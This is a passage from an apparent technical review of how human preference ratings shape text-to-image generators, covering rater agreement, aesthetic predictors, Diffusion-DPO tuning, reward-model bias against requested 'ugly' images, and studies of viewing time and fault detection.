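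Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation, since two human raters disagreed on about 22 percent of pairs in HPD v2. Pham and colleagues do have indirect evidence that Qwen's errors aren't random. When they replaced its labels with human labels, 20 percent of them flipped at random, standard DPO produced a worse generator, with a PickScore of 21.49 instead of 21.71. But Qwen may disagree with people mostly on close pairs, where the choice of label does less harm, so the result doesn't show that realism explains the disagreements.

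A better test would have people mark missing details and rate realism in a random sample of pairs, without knowing which image won. It could also repeat the choice under narrower instructions. For example, *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) instructed raters to judge only how well an image matched the prompt, and to ignore realism and beauty unless the prompt required them. Most pairs of raters reached moderate to substantial agreement under these instructions. If a realistic image with a missing detail won the general choice but lost the narrower one, that would show that raters could see the omission but had ignored it or given it little weight in the general choice.

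Realism also differs from gloss, since oversaturated, plastic-looking pictures usually look less like photographs. Raters who reward realism should therefore penalize such pictures. They would be good at spotting the oversaturation that training on HPSv2 can cause, but bad at noticing that a realistic picture has left something out. Kirstain and colleagues guess that people prefer vivid images, which is nearly the opposite preference. Neither team measured the feature it had in mind, so we can't yet say which preference is more common.

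### How far raters agree

A regression on pooled choices estimates an average taste, and the average means more when raters agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because people also agree by chance. Researchers therefore often use a corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50 percent, the 78.1 percent agreement in HPD v2 becomes 0.56, and the roughly 65 percent in ImageReward becomes 0.30.

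Agreement looks higher when the questions are narrower. The annotators in *VisionReward*, who were trained and had more than ten examples for each judgment, gave consistent answers 89 percent of the time. But some of that agreement could be chance, which is more likely when most answers are the same. If 80 percent of the answers were "yes", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 68 percent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance would then be 0.67, compared with 0.79 if the answers were evenly split.

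Many records can't be used to check whether raters agree because too few of the same images were judged by more than one person. Each choice in HPD v2 comes from one person, and so does each judgment in the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, who calculated agreement over all the ratings that each generator received. Their result shows that raters tended to agree about which generators are good, but those raters could still often disagree about a particular pair of images.

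The same study compared AI researchers' ratings with those of college students on a subset of the images. The ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute, and kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70. The researchers' overall ranking of generators also correlated at 0.87 with the ranking on ImgSys, a public leaderboard. Familiarity with generated images therefore doesn't seem to change people's taste completely.

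But AI researchers aren't experts in art or photography, and there are hints that such experts might reward gloss and strong color less. In one experiment, people with little interest in art liked glossy prints more. In another, lay participants often preferred a model's color edits to a professional's. Neither experiment used recorded choices between generated images or had experts and lay people judge the same pairs.

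### Who supplied the ratings

Raters can also choose an image for reasons other than the one a dataset's name suggests. *Human Preference Score* (2023) took its choices from a channel on the chat service Discord, where a user typed a prompt, received several images and sent one back for the software to refine. A user might pick an image with a promising composition and a bad hand, hoping that refinement would fix the hand, but the dataset records this as a preference. The dataset does draw on many people, with 2,659 users and no more than 267 choices from any of them.

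The LAION Aesthetic Predictor is much more influential but depends on ratings from fewer people. It estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, without using the image's prompt. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets for training AI, used it to select images that developers used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Researchers also use it to evaluate generated images, and Pham and colleagues report it as one of their three measures. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested what the predictor favors and traced the ratings it was trained on.

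| Training dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of a photography competition website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, they probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste leaned toward fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. For most images in the second and third datasets, the score comes from a single person.

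Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and counted how many scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. The predictor gave such scores to 5.9 percent of the realist works, 0.1 percent of the pop art and none of the 2,782 abstract expressionist works. Among individual painters, 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted city scenes, reached the threshold, as did one of 762 by Picasso. The researchers conclude that the score is more accurately called a measure of photorealism.

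The low scores for pop art, much of which has strong, flat colors, suggest that vivid color alone doesn't earn a high score. This fits the claim in *DeDPO* that people reward realism but doesn't confirm it, because the audit tested the predictor, not the raters. About 60 percent of the training images were photographs, so the predictor may have had little chance to learn which abstract paintings people like. LAION's founder also explained in a video that he chose the model's design and the mix of datasets partly by his own taste. Tracing the bias to the raters would require showing that they scored realistic images higher than equally good unrealistic ones.

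The predictor also loses information when it combines ratings. Voters on the photography website judged how well a picture suited a competition's theme, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor treats those scores as general ratings of beauty. It also learns only each picture's average score, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half disliked can get the same middling score as one that nobody cared about. The pictures that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

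## What happens when generators are tuned on human choices

Another way to find out what raters reward is to train a generator on their choices and see how its pictures change. The best-known method, Diffusion-DPO, applies direct preference optimization to diffusion models, which make a picture by gradually removing noise. It needs no separate reward model, so it might seem to show what raters want without a reward model's errors.

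### How Diffusion-DPO learns from a pair

During ordinary training, a diffusion model sees images with random noise added and predicts the noise. The gap between the predicted and actual noise is its error. A lower error on an image means, roughly, that the model is more likely to produce images like it. Diffusion-DPO uses this error as follows:

1. Take a prompt, the image a rater chose and the image the rater rejected.
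2. Add random noise to both images.
3. Have the generator and a frozen copy of its original version predict the noise in each image.
4. For each image, subtract the frozen copy's error from the generator's error. A negative result means the generator now does better on that image than it originally did.
5. Adjust the generator to make this result lower for the chosen image than for the rejected one.

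Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, give a loss for a related method that covers this one as a special case. If D_c is the result of step 4 for the chosen image and D_r the result for the rejected one, the loss is

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−k × (D_r − D_c))))

The constant k sets how much a small change in error affects the loss. At first the generator and the frozen copy are identical, so D_c and D_r are both zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose k is 1,000, the error on the chosen image falls from 0.100 to 0.098, and the error on the rejected image rises from 0.100 to 0.101. Then D_r − D_c is 0.003, and the loss drops to 0.05.

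### The reward model inside the generator

Diffusion-DPO fits a reward to human choices with the same logistic function that developers use to fit a reward model, but it stores the reward in the generator. An image's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio, the tuned generator's probability of producing the image divided by the original generator's. This implicit reward can pick up raters' taste for vivid color, just as an ordinary reward model can.

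The tuned generator's output isn't a direct record of human judgment, because the raters compared a limited number of older images and haven't seen the new ones. Their choices indicate which way to change the images, but not by how much.

Gu and colleagues' results show that the generator moves beyond the images raters chose. They first trained two generators to imitate the chosen images in Pick-a-Pic. This raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.95 to 21.50 but lowered that of the stronger SDXL from 22.69 to 22.07, which they attribute to the quality of the dataset's images. Diffusion-DPO raised both models' original scores, to 21.40 and 23.16 respectively. SDXL's images were already better than most of those in the dataset, so it could improve only by learning what separated the chosen images from the rejected ones and going further in that direction.

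### When the preference is known in advance

A second experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how this tuning can go wrong. They used editing software to give images from Pick-a-Pic the look of a Van Gogh painting, a pencil sketch or a winter scene. They then labeled each edited image as chosen and an unedited one as rejected. No human raters were involved, so the researchers knew the exact preference in the data, which was for the edited look.

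They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate the edited images, then tuned it further on the pairs. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance between the generator's images and the edited ones. This is a standard statistic for comparing two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are closer.

| Style | Imitation only | Imitation, then Diffusion-DPO | Imitation, then Diffusion-RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
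| Van Gogh | 15.34 | 47.47 | 13.25 |
| Sketch | 20.56 | 24.92 | 17.54 |
| Winter | 16.31 | 26.26 | 14.50 |

Gu and colleagues found that tuning with Diffusion-DPO made images less like the preferred ones, with too much green in the Van Gogh backgrounds, snowflakes that hid the subject of the winter scenes, and black blocks in the sketches. The simulated rater preferred snow to no snow, but showed no preference for snow that heavy. Similarly, if a generator becomes garish after tuning on human choices, that doesn't prove people like garish pictures, because they may only have preferred a little more color to a little less.

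Tuning doesn't always cause this overshoot. Diffusion-DPO moved SDXL's images further from the sketch style but slightly closer to the other two styles. Diffusion-RPO, the team's own method, brought the images closer in all six cases. It compares each chosen image with rejected images for other prompts as well as those for its own prompt, and gives more weight to pairs with similar content.

### Artifacts that nobody chose

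In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues at Krea, which makes image generators and editing tools, describe another side effect of DPO. They observe that the generator often reduces the loss by making both the preferred and the rejected image less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

The formula allows this. Suppose the error on the chosen image rises from 0.100 to 0.102 and the error on the rejected image rises from 0.100 to 0.105. D_r − D_c is again 0.003 and the loss is again 0.05, although the generator has become worse at producing the image people liked. Lee and colleagues say that this drift eventually appears as high-frequency artifacts, unwanted patterns in the finest detail. They changed the loss to reduce the drift but give no figures for how common the artifacts were before or after the change.

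If they are right, some of the harsh, busy texture in tuned images comes from the training method. Raters may never have seen such texture, and we would need to show that they choose images with it before attributing it to their preferences.

### How tuned images look

Gu and colleagues report that their tuned version of SDXL produced images with finer details, better lighting, more vivid colors and a closer match to the prompt. Most of these are surface features that reward models are accused of favoring, yet this model was tuned only on human choices.

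But the team judged this by eye, and its two main examples come from prompts that ask for color, so more vivid color is the right response. One prompt describes a candy maker in a bright dress among multicolored candies, and the other asks for "a colorful anime painting of a sugar glider". A fairer test would measure saturation on prompts that don't mention color and on some that ask for muted tones.

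The automated scores don't clearly show a shift toward vividness either. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's HPSv2 score slightly on one set of prompts (27.90 to 28.08) and lowered it slightly on another (27.72 to 27.64). SDXL's LAION aesthetic score barely changed on the first set (6.135 to 6.139). If tuning on Pick-a-Pic had mainly added the vivid color and detail that raise HPSv2 scores, we would expect those scores to rise more consistently.

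Gu and colleagues report no human win rates. They considered human evaluation too expensive and hard to reproduce, although workers hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk had compared images for Diffusion-DPO. Even a high win rate would not show why people preferred the images. Stability AI also used DPO on Stable Diffusion 3, and the tuned images generally looked better and contained fewer spelling mistakes. People who prefer such images may be responding to the spelling, the look or both.

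### The comparison that would settle it

The most informative experiment would save a generator at several stages of tuning and show raters its images from each stage. The prompts and random seeds would stay the same, and the researchers would measure saturation, detail and errors at every stage. Some raters would decide quickly and others would inspect the images carefully. The results might look like this made-up example:

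| Training steps | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick raters who prefer the tuned image to the original | 60% | 68% | 72% | 58% |
| Careful raters who prefer the tuned image to the original | 60% | 64% | 54% | 35% |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, quick raters like the images more and careful raters like them less. A developer who relied on quick raters would stop at 2,000 steps and pick a worse generator than the one at 1,000. If both groups peaked at 1,000 steps, quick ratings would be enough to decide when to stop. The test would also show whether ratings peak before or after the colors become unnatural.

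A short search found no published study with this design. The closest evidence is from the two photo-editing studies. People preferred a learned color edit to a professional's, but they found a deliberately strengthened edit less beautiful than the default. Neither study followed a single generator through training.

In Krea's report, Lee and colleagues write that high saturation and texture problems were common in early versions of Krea 2, and that training on a small set of carefully chosen images, before any preference tuning, helped to fix them. They also write that the company had tried to remove AI-generated images from the data for the first stage of training. At least in this generator, then, the excess color can't have come from preference tuning and probably didn't come from copying other generators. Both observations are the developer's claims, without published data.

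The other observation concerns reinforcement learning, the last main stage of training. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only aesthetics and agreement with the prompt, the generator could produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. They say people find these faults obvious, while general-purpose vision-language models often miss them. The team added a reward model specifically for detecting such faults.

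This supports the usual view that human judgment exposes what automated scores miss. But the people at Krea know what to look for, and the report omits how long they looked. An image that looks plausible at first might still win votes from raters who only glance at it.

### Krea's account of the "AI look"

Users of image generators often complain of an "AI look", usually meaning shiny or waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and excessive color. According to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*, the German company Black Forest Labs released a generator on July 31, 2025, that was made with Krea to avoid this look. Krea's Sangwu Lee wrote on Hacker News that the look, with its plastic skin, had been the biggest complaint about the FLUX.1 generators.

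Krea blames much of the "AI look" on preference data. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* summarizes Krea's view that public preference datasets often introduced a bias toward symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions. In the inpainting study, however, training on HPSv2's pairs made one generator's images too bright and too intricate, and excessive detail is nearly the opposite of soft texture. The "AI look" therefore probably covers several faults, and one taste among raters is unlikely to explain them all.

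Krea also argues that combining many people's tastes produces a compromise that pleases nobody. Bradley–Terry scores show how this can happen. Suppose half the raters love dramatic fashion photographs and half love minimalist drawings. The scores are made up:

| Image | Score from fashion lovers | Score from drawing lovers |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic fashion photograph | 2 | −2 |
| Minimalist drawing | −2 | 2 |
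| Polished, inoffensive picture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fashion lovers choose the polished picture over the fashion photograph 18 percent of the time, and drawing lovers choose it 92 percent of the time, so it is chosen 55 percent of the time overall. By symmetry, it is also chosen over the drawing 55 percent of the time. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will give the polished picture the highest score, and a generator tuned hard on that score will make such pictures for everybody. But each rater would choose their own favorite over it 82 percent of the time.

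The blandness in this example comes from fitting a single score to raters who disagree. None of them makes a mistake or particularly likes polish, so more careful raters would not help. The outcome would change if the reward model were given information about who was asking.

Pairwise choices also fail to capture a lack of variety, because each rater judges only one pair and can't see that a thousand pictures from the same generator look alike. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem with Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the generator. When trained on rewards for the resulting images, the expander could settle into a single safe style that scored well. They added a reward for variety among images from the same prompt, but the variety quickly disappeared if this reward was too small.

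### A few labelers with a defined taste

Krea responded by collecting preferences from a narrower group of people. ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human* reports that the company used internal labelers who understood its aesthetic goals, and first trained the generator on fewer than a million carefully selected images. For Krea 2, the company again had its own people annotate images, choosing those who knew the generator's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

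Krea's approach avoids the averaging problem. Labelers who know a generator's typical output may also be harder to fool. But the generator then depends on a small group's taste, as the LAION Aesthetic Predictor partly does, and consistency doesn't help people who dislike that taste. Krea also changed the training images and the labelers at the same time, so we can't tell which change removed the AI look.

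Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* is an apparent counterexample to the idea that people reward saturation. The company says that its new generator overcomes the oversaturated look, and that in human preference assessments it beats earlier open generators and is on par with the company's closed generator, FLUX1.1 [pro]. If raters strongly favored saturated images, a generator with less saturated images should have done worse in these assessments.

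But a tie doesn't show that raters were indifferent to color. FLUX.1 Krea may have lost votes on color and won them back with better realism or composition. A tie could also come from two groups of raters with opposite tastes.

Black Forest Labs doesn't give the number of raters, the question they answered, the prompts or the win rates. It also compares two generators that differ in more than saturation. If the claim is accurate, the result suggests that developers don't have to oversaturate images to do well with raters. A stronger test would be to raise the saturation of FLUX.1 Krea's own images by a fixed amount and see which version people choose.

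Krea 2 offers similar evidence. Krea (2026) introduced it as an alternative to generators that default to images that are "polished, safe, and nice". Lee and colleagues place it among the top ten on the text-to-image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and second among independent laboratories. According to the project's GitHub page, it ranks first among them. Either position would mean that a generator designed for variety can compete with polished ones, although a leaderboard position is weak evidence of which features earned it.

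Some users want more saturated color than Krea 2 produces. One of them published *Krea-2-Turbo_clear*, a modified version with higher saturation, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It is intended especially for anime illustrations. One person's modification doesn't show how common this taste is, but it suggests that the right amount of color depends on the kind of picture.

### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

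A preference for polished images matters most when the user has asked for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this by requesting pictures that most people would consider bad. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* is a position paper, so it argues for a view as well as reporting their experiments.

The team took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four undesirable qualities, such as blur, dull color, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Ten generators each made one image from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A vision-language model then judged which image better fit the rewritten prompt, and its judgments agreed well with human evaluators' (a kappa of 0.80).

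The researchers then gave reward models the rewritten prompt and checked whether they scored the better-fitting image higher. One prompt described a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus. HPSv3 gave 14.56 to the clear picture made from the ordinary caption and 11.89 to the dim one that matched the prompt.

| Model | Correct image scored higher | Ability to separate right from wrong (0.5 is chance) |
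|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| HPS | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.53 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.39 |

BLIP and CLIP both match images to text, and neither was trained on human preferences. Several of the reward models started from one of them, and all of those did worse than both, so the prompts weren't too complicated for models of this kind. Training on preferences had made these reward models less responsive to the prompt, or more responsive to something else, presumably conventional beauty.

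The ranking of the reward models may also depend on whose choices they were trained on. PickScore and HPS, which did best, were trained on choices people made between images for their own prompts, while HPSv2.1 and ImageReward were trained on labelers' judgments of images for other people's prompts. The labelers for HPSv2's dataset were told to put appeal first, so HPSv2.1 may have scored low because it accurately learned that priority. The models differ in other ways too, so this explanation needs a direct test.

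Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with emotions. They edited the same face to look happy, sad, angry or afraid. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 preferred the happy face 81 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for HPSv2 and 4 percent for BLIP.

HPSv3 also gave low scores to famous paintings. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while pictures that Google's generator Nano Banana made from the ordinary captions averaged 12.1. This is weaker evidence, because HPSv3 learned mainly from generated images and photographs and may be unreliable on paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the reason makes no difference to an artist, since a generator tuned on such scores will avoid these styles.

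### How tuned generators handle the same prompts

The team measured how far each generator moved away from conventional polish when prompted to. They scored both images with HPSv3, using the ordinary caption as the prompt. A large drop in score means the generator did make a less attractive picture.

| Generator | Drop in HPSv3 score | Score of the requested ugly image |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 3.17 | 9.07 |
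| DanceFlux, tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 1.11 | 12.78 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 4.37 | 7.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 5.18 | 6.54 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 2.78 | 10.68 |
| Nano Banana | 9.35 | 2.74 |

DanceFlux barely followed requests for ugly pictures. In about 64 percent of cases, the picture it made for the request fitted it no better than its ordinary picture did. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore also made the requested images more polished, but it didn't significantly reduce how often they fitted the rewritten prompt better than the ordinary image did (p = 0.57). A generator can therefore add polish and still follow the request to some degree.

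FLUX.1 Krea did best in the FLUX family, even though Krea had tuned it on preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, which the comparison can't distinguish: tuning to a narrower taste may have preserved some flexibility, or the model may just have started from a less heavily tuned version of FLUX.

This evidence doesn't show that people would penalize the ugly images, because the experiment's only human evaluators judged which image fitted the request. They mostly agreed with the vision-language model. People apparently don't make HPSv3's mistake when asked about the prompt, so human judgment is a good way to catch it. Raters asked which picture they like might still choose the clean one. Asking one group about fit and another about preference, using the same pairs, would show how much of the reward models' bias comes from the question.

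### Whether an average taste is a fair default

An obvious reply to Guo and colleagues is that generators should make attractive pictures because most people want them. Someone who types "a dog in a park" rarely wants a blurry dog. The position paper also discusses the objection that blur and noise are technical flaws that nobody needs a generator to reproduce.

Guo and colleagues concede that an average preference exists as a statistical fact and that a system may reasonably follow it by default, but they object to the default overriding explicit instructions. They say that lack of clarity is the only quality they tested that could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use even blur deliberately, for example to suggest motion. They compare a generator that won't produce an ugly picture to photo-editing software that doesn't allow users to blur anything. They also cite Nano Banana,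 which makes conventionally good pictures and follows requests for bad ones, as evidence that developers can build a generator that does both.

They have the better argument about explicit requests. A user who asks for a dim street and gets a bright one has received the wrong picture, no matter how many people would like it. The experiments provide less evidence about how often this matters. A language model wrote the prompts, and many specify several faults at once in words few users would choose, such as "chaotic, unfinished visual noise". If such requests are rare, a developer might lose little by handling them badly, though the same bias could affect common requests for muted color or a sad expression.

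When the prompt leaves the style open, the output still has to have some style, and an average taste is a reasonable starting point. But it doesn't always serve the majority. In the example with fashion photographs and drawings, the polished picture won the combined vote even though every rater preferred something else. Before calling a default the majority's choice, a developer would need to know whether most people rank it first or merely dislike it least.

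In the poster for their position paper, Guo and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing glossy pictures may come to think that good images look glossy. Those people's choices would then enter the next preference dataset and push the next generator further toward gloss. The team offers no measurements of this, and people might equally tire of the look, as the complaints about FLUX.1 suggest some already have. Researchers could test this by showing the same image pairs to new raters every year. If the share choosing the glossier image rose, a generator could gain votes without improving, because raters' taste would have shifted toward its style.

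## Does a short look favor surface features?

If raters reward color and gloss because they decide quickly, giving them more time should improve their judgments. The extra time might weaken their taste for strong color, or it might leave that taste unchanged but let them notice more faults. In the second case, it won't change how they choose between two faultless pictures, even if one is much more vivid.

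### What people see in a glance

Models of art perception divide looking at a picture into stages, which gives a reason to suspect that quick judgments favor surface features. The visual system first registers surface properties such as color and contrast, without using what the viewer knows. The viewer then recognizes the subject, compares the picture with memories and expectations, and works out what it means. Each pass can lead to another look.

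Leder, Hakala and colleagues (2022), in *Swipes and Saves*, apply this kind of model to phone photographs. Earlier papers estimated that one pass takes about half a second and that judgments settle after about six seconds. Leder and colleagues propose that people swiping through photographs decide quickly, based on visual qualities such as brightness and focus. They suggest that people decide more slowly when choosing a favorite to keep or share, and give more weight to content and personal meaning. The review doesn't test this working hypothesis.

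A hurried rater is in much the same position as someone swiping, but people can notice content before surface features even in a very short look. *Gist Perception of Image Composition in Abstract Artworks* (Schwabe, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment on how people recognize similarities between paintings. What the paintings depicted had an effect after only 10 milliseconds, while their style had one only from 50 milliseconds.

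According to the vision research that Schwabe and colleagues review, a first impression preserves the overall arrangement of a scene but loses small local details. A rater who glances at a picture might see that it shows a woman playing a guitar but miss that she has six fingers on one hand. The shrunken images that HPSv2 scores lose fine detail in a similar way.

### Saturated paintings at a glance and at leisure

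To show that a short look strengthens the preference for saturated pictures, an experiment has to vary both saturation and viewing time. People who like saturated pictures at a glance may like them just as much a minute later. The experiment has to find an interaction, in which the preference for the more saturated version shrinks as people look longer.

Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, ran such an experiment with 72 psychology students as laypeople and 75 students of art history or design as experts. They chose 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings with muted colors and made a second version of each with 50 to 80 percent more saturation, aiming for a change that was clearly visible but not garish.

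Each participant rated eight of the paintings in both versions. They first saw each image for 100 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that stopped them from processing it further, and rated how much they liked the image from 0 to 100. They then saw the same images for as long as they wished. The table gives the average ratings over both viewing times.

| Viewers | Original | More saturated | Difference |
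|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 46.5 | 49.4 | +2.9 |
| Experts | 49.8 | 49.2 | −0.7 |

Laypeople liked the more saturated versions better, but only by about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. Experts showed no significant preference. Viewing time had no significant effect on overall liking in either group.

It's less clear whether time changed the preference for saturation. Reymond and colleagues don't report a test of that interaction for all participants together, but they do report a significant three-way interaction between saturation, viewing time and expertise (p = 0.006), so time changed the effect of saturation differently for experts and laypeople. This could mean that, with more time, experts liked the saturated versions less, laypeople liked them more, or both. The researchers favor an explanation based on experts, who may pay more attention to content when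 they have time, but they don't report testing the interaction between saturation and time within each group.

Other ratings suggest that strong color kept its appeal for laypeople. During the unlimited viewing, they found the more saturated paintings more interesting than the originals (2.74 against 2.55 on a five-point scale) and less boring (2.13 against 2.33). Experts found them more confusing (2.05 against 1.80). Laypeople spent a median of 45 seconds on each image and its questions, so if their interest in strong color came only from a glance, it should have faded by then.

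Reymond and colleagues also report that liking was stable across the two viewing times, with correlations of about 0.83 for laypeople and 0.7 for experts. But these correlations compare each participant's average rating at one viewing time with their average at the other. They would be high if some people gave higher ratings than others at both, even if everyone's favorite painting had changed. Participants always saw the brief version first, so they may have remembered their earlier ratings and tried to be consistent.

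Another experiment fits the claim better, at least for people who know about art. As Reymond and colleagues describe it, Pelowski and colleagues showed people kitsch paintings with bright, highly saturated colors for 100, 500 or 6,000 milliseconds. Those who knew more about art liked the paintings less at the two longer times. But kitsch paintings also have sentimental subjects, so these viewers may have been reacting to the subject rather than the color. Experts and laypeople also already differed at 100 milliseconds.

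These results give little reason to expect that ordinary raters would stop liking moderate extra color if they looked longer. In Laeng and colleagues' laboratory study of paintings, students who saw each pair for ten seconds still preferred higher color contrast.

### Pleasure after one second and after thirty

If beauty took a long time to develop, a quick rating would measure something other than what the rater eventually feels. Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017), in *Beauty at a glance*, tested this by showing 21 people images for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds. Participants had chosen some of the images themselves as "movingly beautiful". Others were pleasant photographs or plain pictures of furniture. In some trials, participants sucked a candy instead.

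Participants reported their pleasure continuously by spreading two fingers on a tablet, wider for more pleasure. Each trial lasted 90 seconds, most of it after the image had gone. At the end they said whether they had felt beauty, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

Pleasure rose and then leveled off, and the level it reached didn't depend significantly on how long the image was on the screen (p = 0.57). Beauty ratings rose slightly with duration, but the correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.60 between beauty and pleasure. The differences between kinds of images didn't change significantly with duration either. People preferred their own beautiful images to pictures of furniture after both one second and thirty seconds.

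This is good evidence against the idea that people need a long look to enjoy a picture. It is weaker evidence about raters, who compare unfamiliar images that often differ much less than a favorite photograph and a piece of furniture do. Brielmann and colleagues didn't vary surface features, and two pictures can give the same average pleasure at every duration even if people's reasons for liking them change. With 21 participants, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

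Display time is also different from thinking time. Brielmann and colleagues didn't follow the image with visual noise, and pleasure from a one-second display peaked after the image disappeared. In their model, pleasure approaches its plateau with a time constant of about 2.5 seconds, so it gets about a third of the way there in one second and 91 percent in six. Some of the delay may come from moving the fingers. A person who sees an image for one second and answers later has had more time to react than a rater who clicks after one second.

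Schwabe and colleagues used much shorter displays and did cut off further processing. They divided 105 people into five groups, each of which saw images for a single duration of 17, 50, 200 or 3,000 milliseconds or for an unlimited time. The images were 20 abstract grayscale drawings and 20 versions in which a computer had shuffled the elements. Participants rated how ordered, harmonious, interesting and pleasing each image was. Because each group had only one duration, nobody could repeat a rating from memory at another.

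Average ratings at 50 milliseconds correlated with those at 3,000 milliseconds on all four scales, most strongly for "ordered". The pattern was less regular for ratings of how pleasing the images were, which correlated between 50 and 3,000 milliseconds but not between 200 and 3,000. The researchers conclude that people can judge structure consistently at a glance, while judgments of pleasure may depend more on personal taste and take longer.

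Ratings at 17 milliseconds didn't correlate with those at 3,000 milliseconds on any scale. At 17 milliseconds, complexity predicted how pleasing and interesting people found the drawings, but at 3,000 milliseconds it predicted neither. The researchers measured complexity by adding up the strength of all the edges in an image, which is similar to the measure of detail used for surface features. The early influence of a surface feature therefore faded, but over times far shorter than any rater takes to decide. The drawings had no color, so the experiment can't show whether an influence of saturation would fade too.

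### Faults take longer to find

The evidence on finding faults is clearer. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, asked visitors to a public website whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The main part of the experiment collected 539,749 answers from 37,568 people about 149 photographs and 450 generated images. After each person's first five images, the website randomly limited viewing time to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit.

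| Display time | Generated images correctly identified | Generated images that people misjudged more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72 to 77 percent between one and five seconds, then leveled off, so people were not just becoming more suspicious as they looked longer. The gain was large for some generated images. Only 27 percent of people identified one such image correctly at one second, but 70 percent did at 20 seconds.

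The researchers also labeled the faults in the harder images. Extra viewing time helped most with functional faults, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Between one second and unlimited viewing, accuracy on images with these faults improved by 18 percent, compared with 11 percent for images with anatomical or stylistic faults. Kamali and colleagues explain that functional faults often lie away from the main subject, and that noticing them requires some knowledge of how the object works.

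Accuracy at one second was almost the same for images with stylistic faults, such as waxy or glossy skin and a cinematic look (60 percent), as for images with anatomical faults (59 percent). Both improved by the same amount with more time. If a glance revealed only the surface, people should have recognized the images with stylistic faults immediately and needed more time for those with bad anatomy. An image could have several kinds of fault at once, which muddies the comparison, but the results fit the idea that people miss details of every sort at a glance better than the idea that they notice the surface more than the content.

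People also seem to check some things more than others. Of the comments on why an image looked generated, 61 percent mentioned anatomy and 21 percent mentioned functional faults. Yet the researchers found functional faults in 59 percent of the harder images and anatomical faults in 51 percent. A rater with plenty of time may still miss a fault where they don't think to look.

The experiment probably differs from ordinary rating in two opposing ways. The researchers chose generated images that didn't look obviously fake, and excluded any that more than 90 percent of people identified as generated. Typical generated images may have more obvious faults, so extra viewing time would matter less. But the participants knew to look for signs of a generator, so raters who only state a preference may miss more, however long they look.

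### How a missed fault changes the vote

A short look can therefore favor a vivid picture without changing anyone's taste. Suppose people choose a vivid picture over a plain one 64 percent of the time if they see no fault in either, as in the laboratory study of paintings. Suppose also that they choose the vivid picture only 20 percent of the time, a made-up figure, if they notice a fault in it.

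The results of Kamali and colleagues give a rough idea of how many people notice. If everyone who sees no clue guesses and is right half the time, an accuracy of 72 percent means that 44 percent saw a clue, and an accuracy of 82 percent means that 64 percent did. The table applies these shares to pairs in which the second picture is always plain and sound.

| First picture | Chosen after 1 second | Chosen after 20 seconds |
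|---|---|---|
| Vivid and sound | 64% | 64% |
| Vivid and flawed | 45% | 36% |
| Plain and flawed | 33% | 26% |

The short look helps the flawed pictures, vivid or not, but doesn't help the one without a flaw. Vivid color benefits because people still see it when they miss the flaw. A generator that produces more vivid color but less accurate anatomy therefore loses fewer votes from quick raters than from slow ones.

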